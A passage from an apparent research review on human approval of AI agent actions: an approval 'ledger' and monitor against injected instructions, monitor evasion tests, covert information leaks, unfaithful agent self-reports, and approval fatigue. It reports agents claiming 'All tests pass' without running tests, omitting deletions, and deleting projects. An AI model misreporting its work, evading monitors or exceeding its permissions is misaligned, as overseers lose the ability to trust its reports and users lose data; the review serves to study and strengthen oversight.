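In the invoice case, "summary totals only" appears at the top of the screen. The file's history and a card showing the exact transfer appear below it. The composed consequence appears directly above the buttons. It begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that sending would transfer the file to the approved auditor. The screen highlights E03 and E04 in the history, and the reviewer can open both.

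The complete log contains every fact on this screen. The third principle adds only the connection between E03, E04 and the send, which someone reading the log must work out. Hossain and colleagues left the monitor's verdict off the screen because it would have given the ledger's users extra information and made the comparison with the log unfair.

FIDES can also turn a blocked action into an approval request, which names the tool and the label that caused the block but doesn't state the combined consequence of the agent's steps. For example, a user may learn that the agent has read something private, but not whether the comment it wants to post contains the private text. Microsoft calls these approvals coarse and wants better ways to explain to users why their approval is needed.

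### What 80 volunteers decided

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. After two practice rounds, each person judged 12 requests, six of which broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some came at the end of 12-step workflows.

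The first three interfaces gave progressively more information. The ledger gave the same information as the third, arranged differently.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Exact call, restriction and chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
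| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the short prompt and the log, and by another 8.3 points between the log and the ledger. People who saw more information also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests and found the work considerably more demanding.

Only the comparison between the log and the ledger tests the effect of combining steps into one stated consequence, because both groups had identical facts. The ledger's users approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests, 10 fewer than the log's users. After adjusting for differences between people, scenarios, subject areas, workflow lengths and the order of requests, Hossain and colleagues estimate a difference of −7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from −19.7 to 3.8. The data are therefore compatible with a large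 benefit, no effect or a small increase in unsafe approvals.

The interval for legitimate approvals is also wide. The ledger's users approved 103 of 120 legitimate requests and the log's users 105, an adjusted difference of −1.7 points with an interval from −10.9 to 7.5. The ledger could be causing users to reject a fair number of legitimate requests without this study detecting it. The adjusted gain in comprehension was 5.1 points, with an interval from −4.1 to 14.8. The ledger's users were 5.4 seconds faster, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds, the only one that excludes zero, and barely.

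Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory. The study gives good reason to show reviewers the relevant evidence, but much weaker reason to believe that combining it into a stated consequence prevents further mistakes. Still, the ledger's users decided faster without doing visibly worse, which is encouraging. Halving the interval would take roughly four times as many participants, and it would then exclude zero if the estimate stayed at −7.9 points.

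Another limitation is that half the requests were unsafe. Volunteers who see violations that often probably stay more alert than an employee who sees one a month.

### How often the monitor finds the violation

Hossain and colleagues assumed that every consequence the volunteers read was correct. In a real product the monitor has to find the consequence, so they also tested the monitor without reviewers. They used 120 moments at which an agent was about to break the user's instructions and 120 matched harmless ones. All 240 were scripted variants of 24 pairs of scenarios, so the cases are not fully independent. They hadn't used these scenarios to develop the monitor.

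The monitor flagged 107 of the 120 violations, a recall of 89.2%. It returned "unknown" for 6 and missed 7. Among the harmless cases, it raised 5 false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. It flagged 38 of 40 local violations, which a reviewer can recognise from the call itself, and 69 of 80 cumulative ones.

They then removed parts of the monitor or made its job harder, and counted how many of the 80 cumulative violations it still flagged.

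| Condition | Cumulative violations flagged | False alarms in 120 harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full monitor | 69 (86.2%) | 5 |
| No lineage links | 48 (60.0%) | 6 |
| No accumulated record of earlier steps | 16 (20.0%) | 3 |
| No comparison with the user's restriction | 30 (37.5%) | 15 |
| Attacks adapted to the monitor | 60 (75.0%) | 5 |
| Incomplete records | 51 (63.8%) | 8 |

A monitor with no record of earlier steps, which is close to checking each action by itself, found only a fifth of the violations. A monitor without the user's restriction could only warn about sensitive actions in general, and it missed most of the violations and raised three times as many false alarms. The restriction therefore matters as much for the monitor as for the reviewer.

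The researchers also connected the monitor to a gate that automatically blocked actions, and tested it with agents running on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Without the gate, the agents carried out an unsafe action in 52 and 58 of 120 attacked runs. With the gate, they did so in 6 and 7 runs. One agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks with the gate, down from 104, and the other completed 106, down from 110. The gate may prevent fewer violations with newer models, which may follow planted instructions less often.

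With the Llama agent, incomplete records raised the number of unsafe actions that got through only from 6 to 8, because the gate also blocked unknown cases. But the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 83.3% to 76.7%. A company that connects the ledger to tools with incomplete logs would mostly notice legitimate tasks failing, and might be tempted to treat "unknown" as "allowed".

### Violations that pass through several files

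The ledger had no advantage over the log for violations that depend on several linked steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with each. Across all cumulative violations, they approved 29 of 80 requests with the log and 22 of 80 with the ledger.

Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may compress these cases too much. Suppose the agent in the invoice case had copied raw rows into a workbook, charted the totals from that workbook, put the chart in a presentation and asked to send the presentation to the auditor. The ledger could correctly state that the presentation was derived from raw invoice rows. A reviewer who knows that the slides show only a chart of totals might reasonably conclude that the rows had been reduced to totals, and approve.

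A step-by-step derivation would show where that reasoning fails:

1. The agent copied 214 raw rows into `working.xlsx`.
2. It made a chart from `working.xlsx`. The chart file includes the rows behind the chart.
3. It placed the chart, with those rows, in `audit-slides.pptx`.
4. It now asks to send `audit-slides.pptx` to the auditor.

The deciding fact, in the second line, is that anyone who opens the chart's data can read the rows. If the agent had pasted the chart as a picture, the file would have been harmless, but the same one-sentence statement would still have been true. The derivation lets the reviewer distinguish the two cases.

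The study doesn't establish that compression caused the failure. The ledger's error rate was about the same on these requests (23%) as overall (24%). Log users made fewer errors on these requests than on unsafe requests in general (23% compared with 33%), so the ledger had less room to improve on the log. With only 30 decisions per interface, chance could also hide a true difference of about 20 points in either direction. A direct test would show one group the sentence and another the derivation for the same requests.

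A derivation has to be selective. *AgentTrails (2026)* describes a tool that turns an agent's chronological record into a graph of which steps supplied data to which others. The paper includes 10 records with dependencies marked by hand, 234 in total or about 23 per record. A reviewer deciding on one email needs only the few that lead to its attachment. The summary could state the consequence in one sentence, then give the derivation below it whenever the path includes more than one intermediate file.

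### Influence that leaves no trail

A derivation can't show some violations because they have no path to trace. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may tell other people when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. The assistant offers slot 10 when a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 when that same busy slot is a confidential interview. Both offered slots are free in either case, so each message contains only permitted information. But the choice between them depends on the secret, so someone who notices the pattern could learn about the interview.

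No private data enters either message, so lineage tracking has nothing to follow. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks one run at a time can't catch this kind of violation without also flagging acceptable runs, because each run is acceptable by itself and only the difference between them is a violation.

Tests of nine language models illustrated the proof. When the models judged the runs one action at a time, eight never blocked a step, and the ninth blocked about as rarely as it did in harmless runs. When shown both runs together, eight models recognised the violation in all 30 trials and one did so in 17.

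An approval request for one message therefore can't state this consequence. A better remedy is to let the assistant see only free and busy times while it writes the message, so the reason can't affect its choice. The problem may also be rare in practice. Pandey and colleagues audited only one model for it, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no such leak in 80 trials.

### When the stated consequence is wrong

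Hossain and colleagues worry that reviewers could trust the ledger when it is wrong. A confident statement that wrongly describes a file as safe could lead them to approve an action they would have questioned after reading the log. The study can't show how serious this risk is, because participants saw only correct statements. The researchers call for a study that includes wrong and incomplete statements and measures how often reviewers notice the problems.

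Combining the two sets of results suggests that errors in about a tenth of the statements could cancel the ledger's whole apparent advantage. Suppose the monitor's 107 correct alerts led to correct statements, and reviewers approved 24.2% of those requests, as they did in the study. That would be about 26 unsafe approvals. If they also approved all 13 violations that the monitor missed or marked "unknown", the total would be 39 of 120, the same as with the chronological log. This is a pessimistic case, and the scenarios in the two tests weren't identical.

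A statement can also raise a false alarm. The ancestry rule records everything that might have gone into a file, so it would list the raw rows even if the agent had opened the workbook and used none of them. "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" would then be false, and a user who checked the attachment might learn to ignore such statements. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handles a similar ambiguity in evidence tracing by marking some links as "candidates", meaning that content may have passed along them.

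The agent's rewriting makes both errors more likely. *Ghost in the Agent (2026)* notes that a model can rephrase or summarise what it reads, or use it to choose a later action, so matching text or tracking files may not reveal the connection to the original source.

The ledger's fourth principle lets reviewers check a statement by opening the events behind it. This helps only if they do so, and the study didn't measure how often they did. Reviewers also can't see a step that the recorder never captured. The wording of the statement should therefore match the evidence. If the log shows the agent copying rows into the file, "contains raw invoice rows" is justified. If it shows only that the agent had the workbook open, the request should read "The agent read raw invoice rows before writing this file. Nobody has checked whether the file contains them."

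## What agents' own summaries leave out

The ledger builds its statement about `report.csv` from recorded events. Without such a ledger, a reviewer usually has to rely on the agent's self-report to learn about earlier steps. Most research on self-reports concerns the message a coding agent writes when it finishes a task. Approval requests are a different kind of message, but the same model writes them from the same record, so they are likely to have the same faults.

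### Four faults

Suppose an agent moves a company's 10,000 customer records to a new system. The new system rejects 212 of them, all for customers with unpaid bills. The agent then deletes the old table without comparing the two systems. Its summary could mislead the owner in four ways.

| Fault | What the agent writes | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "I copied customer records to the new system." | The agent also deleted the old table |
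| False statement | "I copied all 10,000 records." | The new system accepted 9,788 |
| Softened wording | "A few records may need attention." | The new system rejected 212 records, all for customers who owe money |
| Outcome claimed without a check | "Every copied record is correct." | The agent never compared the copies with the originals |

The last sentence is a fault even if it turns out to be true, because the agent had no evidence for it and the owner will assume it did.

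An owner who sees only the summary can question three of these sentences. She can count the records in the new system, ask how many "a few" is, or ask how the agent knows the copies are correct. But nothing in the first sentence prompts a question, because it is true and looks complete, so she would have to think of the deletion herself.

Language models that check summaries also have trouble noticing omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper about AI-written clinical notes, explains that a model can quote an invented symptom as evidence of an error, but an omission leaves no text to quote. A verification panel reviewed candidate errors and upheld 32.2% of the wrong doses, 24.6% of the fabrications and 6.1% of the omissions. Part of that difference may reflect disagreement about which omissions matter. People may be better than models at noticing gaps, since an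 experienced reader knows what a report should contain.

### What 5,851 coding sessions show

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured how much of an agent's work appears in its final message. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. The collection contains 355,942 tool calls, and 82.9% of the sessions used Claude Code.

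A session can leave three records: the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls and its self-report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted the contents of all three into six types of action, such as reading, writing, executing commands and using the network. A language model extracted the claims from each self-report. Simple rules then matched each claim to at most one action in the log, and a model handled the claims the rules couldn't match.

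Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim matches:

omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim) / (actions in the log)

If the log contains ten actions and three claims match three different ones, omission is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan:

divergence = 1 − (longest sequence of steps shared by plan and log) / (steps in the plan)

The shared steps must be in the same order, but other actions can come between them. If the plan is "read, write, execute" and the log is "read, write, network", they share two of three steps, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33.

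The repair index is the share of the self-report's steps that appear in order in the plan, minus the share that appear in order in the log. If the agent in this example reports read, write, execute, all three steps are in the plan and two are in the log, so the index is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. A positive value means the report is closer to the plan than to what happened. An accurate report of read, write, network would give −0.33.

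Recoverability measures how accurately a model, given only the agent's self-report, could list the types of action the agent took. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the list omits actions or includes wrong ones.

| Measure | Sessions | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 5,115 | 0.906 | 0.949 |
| Recoverability | 5,289 | 0.202 | 0.143 |
| Divergence | 2,646 | 0.357 | 0.333 |
| Repair index | 2,327 | 0.105 | 0 |

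On average, a self-report mentioned about one action in eleven, and a reader could recover about a fifth of the log from it.

Reports were closer to the plan than to the log in only 38.7% of sessions, but the repair index rose with divergence (correlation 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that when an agent abandons its plan, its report shifts back toward the plan. If so, reports are least reliable when the agent has done something unexpected, which is when reviewers most need them.

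But some of this relationship follows from the definitions. When the agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan. The report then can't match the plan better than it matches the log, so the repair index can't be above zero. The further the agent departs from the plan, the higher the index can go. Controlling for the lengths of the three records barely changed the result, but it doesn't remove this limit. Pairing each session with a report from a different session and recalculating the correlation would show how much of it the definitions alone produce.

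### Why the omission rate doesn't measure lost risk

Any useful summary omits most actions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, so omission at those medians can't be lower than 1 − 4/59 = 0.93, even if the agent chose the four most important facts. Recoverability also depends on length. A reader who correctly listed four of the 59 actions and nothing else would score 0.13, close to the median of 0.143. The matching rule raises omission further, because it counts "I updated all 12 handlers" as a reference to one action.

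The omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions that went badly, meaning those where developers later changed or removed the agent's code. This suggests that omission is a poor measure of danger.

The actions that most need reporting are also rare. Only 1,148 of the tool calls (0.3%) matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as forced pushes, which can overwrite a project's shared history, and recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't report how often the self-reports omitted these commands, and the average omission rate would be almost the same whether the reports mentioned all of them or none. Even a separate rate would be imperfect, because the pattern includes some harmless actions, such as deleting a build folder, and misses some irreversible ones, such as sending an email.

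In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring the risks that summaries omit. For 37 coding tasks, they had a model extract facts from the full record of the agent's work and write questions about the more important ones. Other runs of the model then answered the 4,799 questions from either the agent's reports or the full record. Runs using the reports scored 52.0%, compared with 92.7% for those using the full record.

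Many of the missing facts were important. Two models independently judged which questions in a sample would matter to a supervisor's decisions. On the 125 that both considered relevant, readers scored 55.3% using the reports and 91.4% using the full record. In one task on Django, a framework for building websites, the agent discovered that some sites might show a server error when a user changed their password and then visited from another device. Its progress reports didn't convey this, so a developer could have accepted the repair without knowing about the risk.

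An agent's report can be incomplete even when its repair succeeds. In the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the fix, the gap at the end was still 34.8 points, even though the researchers had just told the agent to assess the remaining risk. When the researchers asked the agents the questions directly, they answered 93.6% correctly, so a user who knew exactly what to ask could have obtained the information.

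Many of the lost facts concerned events that the report mentioned. Two people examined a sample and estimated that 55% to 59% of the gap came from facts mentioned without enough detail, and 34% to 42% from facts not mentioned at all. One report mentioned a test with a fake version of a database program but didn't identify the two scripts involved or what each one tested. Adding a bare mention of a fact to such reports had no detectable effect on the readers' scores.

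No human supervisor took part in the study, and models did most of the choosing, asking and grading of questions, so the questions may have favoured details that a busy developer wouldn't want. Xu and colleagues also had a model play the supervisor. Its next instructions changed 18.9 points more often when it received a fact missing from the reports than when it received one it already had. But there was only limited evidence that the new instructions used that fact.

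### "All tests pass"

In one self-report in the SWE-chat collection, the agent wrote "All tests pass," but it had never run a test. The relevant part of the log contained twelve actions, and the only commands among them searched the text of the test files. In another report, the agent claimed to have pushed its changes to the shared repository when it had only checked their status. A developer who reads such a claim may reasonably not check it, so a false claim can do more harm than not mentioning the subject.

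Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich can't establish how common these claims are, because their automated judge failed validation. They used a language model to judge whether the log supported each claim, and it labelled 35.3% of claims unsupported. To test the model, they coded 99 of those claims by hand without seeing its labels. The model had marked 66 of the 99 as supported, while they marked only 36. The two sets of labels matched on 55 claims, which gives a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

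They therefore draw no conclusion from the 35.3%, although they think the true figure is higher because the judge favoured the agent. The same model also matched many of the claims to actions for the omission measure. A lenient judge would find too many matches and make the measured omission rate too low, but limiting each claim to one action would make it too high.

Human annotation gives a better estimate. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports against records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). These reports also come from SWE-chat, so the result doesn't show how common such claims are in other collections.

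A separate analysis covered 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. The analysis can't include pure omissions, because users could only challenge claims that agents had made.

Many of the overstated claims followed real work. In one session, the agent passed 225 tests, pushed its code to the wrong place and reported "Done." The changes never reached the pull request (a proposal to add code to a project) that the user wanted updated. In another, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had examined the previous version. In either case, a reviewer who asked for evidence would have received a genuine result that didn't support the claim.

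### Evidence from medicine and science

Clinical notes are a useful comparison because doctors can judge which errors would matter. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors compared 450 notes with transcripts of the consultations. GPT-4 wrote most of the notes in response to a range of prompts. The doctors called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

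| | Fabrications | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) |
| Share of errors that were major | 44% | 16.7% |
| Number of major errors | 84 | 286 |

The two percentages in the first row have different bases, so their ratio doesn't show how much more common omissions were. The counts are easier to compare. A fabrication was more likely than an omission to be serious, but there were more than three times as many serious omissions as serious fabrications. The balance between the two depended heavily on the prompt. One of the two best versions produced 1 major fabrication and 10 major omissions over 25 notes, and the other produced 2 major fabrications and no major omissions. The researchers worked for a company that makes such software, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

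Other clinical studies also found more than one kind of fault. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on summaries in a working records system. They mostly liked the summaries, and the inaccuracies they reported were more often missing or confusing information than fabrication. One summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record had "moderate", so a change in wording can exaggerate a problem as well as understate it. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found both omissions and fabrications in summaries of 100 emergency visits by two older models, though the average error had little potential for harm.

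Summaries of scientific research often omit the conditions attached to a result. One trial found that the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, at two specified doses, in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, omitting the trial's duration, the doses and the comparison with a placebo.

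That example comes from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, in which Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a summary as broader than its source if it dropped quantities or limits on who the result applied to, restated a past-tense result in the present tense, or turned a finding into advice. Three of the models broadened the conclusions of medical abstracts in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in experts' summaries.

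This is a strict standard, since changing "was frequent" to "is common" counts as broadening. Summaries by the Claude models also didn't differ significantly from the originals, and all ten models have newer successors. Still, the same kind of change could easily mislead someone supervising an agent. If an agent shortens "The script worked on a test copy with 50 records" to "The script works", a reviewer might take that as a reason to approve running it on a live database, even though the test is weak evidence that it will work there.

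Readers may also interpret such unqualified statements differently. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, compared how the public, scientists and language models understand claims such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", and found that their interpretations differed.

Asking models to be accurate doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models to avoid inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly twice as high as when they simply asked for a summary.

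### Compulsory risk fields

A compulsory field such as "Irreversible actions" or "Checks not run" forces the agent to write something about that risk, which turns an omission into a claim that someone can check. In the customer-records example, the agent would have to report the deletion or write "none", and software could detect that "none" was false by comparing it with the log. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports a similar change in how models judge clinical notes. The best prompt found by an automatic search had the judge list items and check whether each was present.

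The medical evidence for this approach is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the fields. In one series of experiments by Asgari and colleagues, major omissions across 25 notes fell from 61 to 0 as the researchers revised the prompt. The prompt that produced 61 omissions already required the model to complete every field or write that the transcript didn't mention it. Later prompts added rules about what to write, such as always recording whether the patient has drug allergies and including important symptoms that the patient doesn't have. For an agent, "List every file you deleted and whether a backup exists" is therefore likely to work better than "Describe any risks". The researchers tested each new prompt on the same 25 transcripts, so the zero probably understates how many omissions new transcripts would produce.

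More elaborate processing can make a summary worse. When the same researchers had the model extract a list of facts before writing the note, it made 47 major omissions and 25 major fabrications, compared with 24 and 4 with a structured prompt.

Xu and colleagues tested structured additions to coding agents' reports. Readers answered 51.2% of questions correctly from the original reports and 51.8% after the researchers added an ordinary summary. A structured summary raised this to 59.7%, and one aimed at the kinds of facts that reports often leave out raised it to 68.6%. But this last summary was much longer, with a median of about 5,700 characters compared with 1,600 for the ordinary summary.

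Much of the benefit may come from that extra length. In a separate test, the researchers rewrote whole reports from the full record at about the same length. Ordinary and targeted rewrites both improved scores by a little over eight points, with no detectable difference between them. Among added summaries of similar length, targeting helped by only about 2.5 points. So a designer with room for only a few lines shouldn't expect the large gain from the longer version.

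The fields in a summary form still don't cover any risk that nobody listed. An agent that emails a confidential file could fill in "Files deleted", "Tests not run" and "Money spent" accurately without mentioning the email.

### Linking claims to the log

Software can link each claim about an action to the tool call that carried it out. "I pushed the changes" would link to the push command, or appear without a link if the log contained no such command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend this and point to several systems that already do it.

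The same links can help find omissions. The software can search the log entries that no claim links to for irreversible commands and list them below the summary. In the customer-records example, the list would include the deletion of the old table. Ordinary code can recognize many of these commands, so the list wouldn't depend on the agent mentioning them. The list would still miss unfamiliar commands and include harmless ones.

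A claim about an outcome needs a link to the check that verified it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking outcome claims that have no such check in the log. "All tests pass" would then carry a note such as "No test run found". This could affect many reports, since 32.0% of the claims in their study were about outcomes.

An agent can run a check and still make a claim that the check doesn't support. In a case described by Yang and colleagues, an agent reported "All clean" after running a program that looks for errors in code. The agent had filtered the program's output down to one line, which showed that the program had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The same line can appear when the program has found errors, and a later run did find one. A link to the filtered line would have made the claim look well supported.

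They therefore want each claim to include the version of the work it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and anything still unverified. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. It would have been better to report that the plugin started with the stand-in and that nobody had tried it with the real program. The proposal is sensible, but nobody has tested whether such reports improve users' decisions.

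A model can help check whether a record supports a claim. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses the model GPT-6 Astra and a checklist based on the faults they had found. It caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 59.71%, and 78.75% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. FaithDetector did far better than the failed judge in the earlier study, though the two tests used different claims and standards. The researchers caution that their annotations may share some of the detector's errors.

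FaithDetector starts from the claims in a report, so it can't find omissions. Using it to train agents could encourage omissions, because an agent can avoid false claims by making fewer claims. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported adding a tooltip in seven places but had missed one. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error but also hide the work the agent had done and the place it had missed. Yang and colleagues recommend scoring overcautious reports separately from accurate ones.

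### Asking a second model what is missing

A second model can read the full record and the summary, then list what the summary left out. The reviewer can then judge a short list of possible gaps instead of searching for them. But models are poor at finding missing text. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original document beside a copy with parts deleted and asked what was missing. They did badly, although simple rules can solve the task. Newer models may do better, but *AbsenceBench* warns that finding its simple deletions wouldn't show that a model can find subtler gaps, such as missing evidence.

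Specialized tools can improve on a general model at finding omissions. *OmitEHR* (2026) lists possible omissions from AI-written hospital summaries. For each of 25 summaries, two clinicians reviewed its ten highest-ranked suggestions and ten from a process built on the small model GPT-5-mini.

| | *OmitEHR* | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
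| Omissions per summary confirmed by both | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Summaries with at least one omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

Even the better tool produced an average of more than four suggestions out of ten that neither clinician confirmed, and both clinicians confirmed only about half of the rest. Ten suggestions per summary is also a lot to read before approving one action. When the clinicians considered only the top suggestion, the two tools performed about equally well, so the better tool's advantage depended on having time to read further.

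In the auditor's case, the planted instructions could also mislead the second model into leaving the copying of raw invoice rows off its list of omissions. An empty list could make a reviewer more confident in a bad summary. A request should therefore describe the result as "The second model found no omissions", not "Nothing is missing".

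## How often to ask and how much to put in one request

A request that is accurate and includes every important fact is no safeguard if the reviewer approves it without reading it. Whether reviewers read requests depends partly on how many they get and how much each one covers.

### Approval fatigue

Reviewers develop approval fatigue when they read requests carefully and keep finding nothing wrong. A developer who reads 40 harmless requests in a day learns that reading them makes no difference, and the 41st looks much like the others even if its command would delete a database.

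In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because respondents were describing their own habits. One interviewee said that having to click something every 10 seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

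People who are careful in the rest of their work also get tired of requests. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to look less closely at the requests they still received.

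Knowing about the dangers didn't make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and answer more requests.

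A long history of approvals is therefore hard to interpret. Salerno and colleagues advise tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. Software that stops asking about a command because the user has approved it 40 times may be relying on answers the user barely thought about.

### Anthropic's figures

The largest set of figures on approvals comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

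An approval rate of 97% doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless. If 1% of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them, and Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rejection rate for plans is also a poor measure of attention, because a plan contains many choices that a user might want to change for reasons unrelated to safety, while a request to run `npm test` contains almost none.

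Anthropic's experiment is better evidence, because the right answer was known. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

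Testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%). Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate didn't change with session length.

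With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. It is much less certain how well the figure applies to ordinary users. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, in a post announcing that the product would become the default. The testers weren't working in their own code, so they risked nothing of their own, and they could reasonably have assumed that the test environment was disposable. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Anthropic's testers might have refused more often on a computer that held their own work.

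Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment didn't track anyone's attention over time. The drop from 17% to 5% is between testers who saw the command early and others who saw it late. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when each tester would see the command. Unless the timing was random, the late group could include more people who clicked quickly from the start. The drop is consistent with fatigue, but the size of fatigue's effect is uncertain.

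Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, which is the most important missing figure. A tester who refused one prompt in seven at random would also have caught about 14% of the dangerous commands. The 3% refusal rate in ordinary use suggests that the testers weren't doing this, but that rate comes from different people doing different work.

The post also doesn't report how often the classifier blocked safe commands in the experiment. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives figures from other tests. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted.

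Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues did much better than 13.6%. Even with the short prompt, they refused 45% of the unsafe requests and few of the legitimate ones. However, half of the requests they saw were unsafe, and they had no other work to do.

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred, by the model's grading, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may prefer to approve actions themselves, which could explain some or all of the difference.

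Strong evidence suggests that quick answers to routine prompts provide little protection. It doesn't show that a classifier is better than an attentive person with a well-written request, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it is. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. The earlier post describes auto mode as "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

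By 12 November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode by default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Most users will now see far fewer approval prompts unless they change the setting. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

### Damage that nobody reviewed

Missing or failed user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Six involved both problems.

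The paper argues that frequent, uninformative prompts lead people to turn the prompts off. Protections that get in the way can also lead people to disable them. One user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, disabled its delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

These reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because people rarely post about sessions in which nothing went wrong. Nor can they show whether a reviewer would have refused the actions that ran automatically. Other causes were also more common than poor review. Mistakes by the model contributed to 168 reports, and weaknesses in the software around it contributed to 218. (A report could have several causes.)

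In cases where the reports made clear whether the user could recover, the harm was easy to fix in 31%, took substantial effort to fix in 29%, and was partly or wholly permanent in 40%. Reviewing work afterwards would have been enough for many of these users, but not for those whose loss was permanent.

### Commands, batches, plans and finished work

Asking less often usually means putting more into each request. Suppose a company tells an agent to merge duplicate customer records, and the agent finds 60 pairs. It could ask for approval in four ways.

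| What the reviewer approves | What the reviewer sees | What the request can hide |
|---|---|---|
| One command | "Merge records 1041 and 2207?", 60 times | What the steps add up to |
| A batch | "Merge these 60 pairs?" | One pair that is really two people with the same name |
| A plan | "Find duplicates, merge them, tell the customers" | Which records the agent will choose, and what it will do if a merge fails |
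| Finished work | The merged customer list | How the agent got there, and any emails it has already sent |

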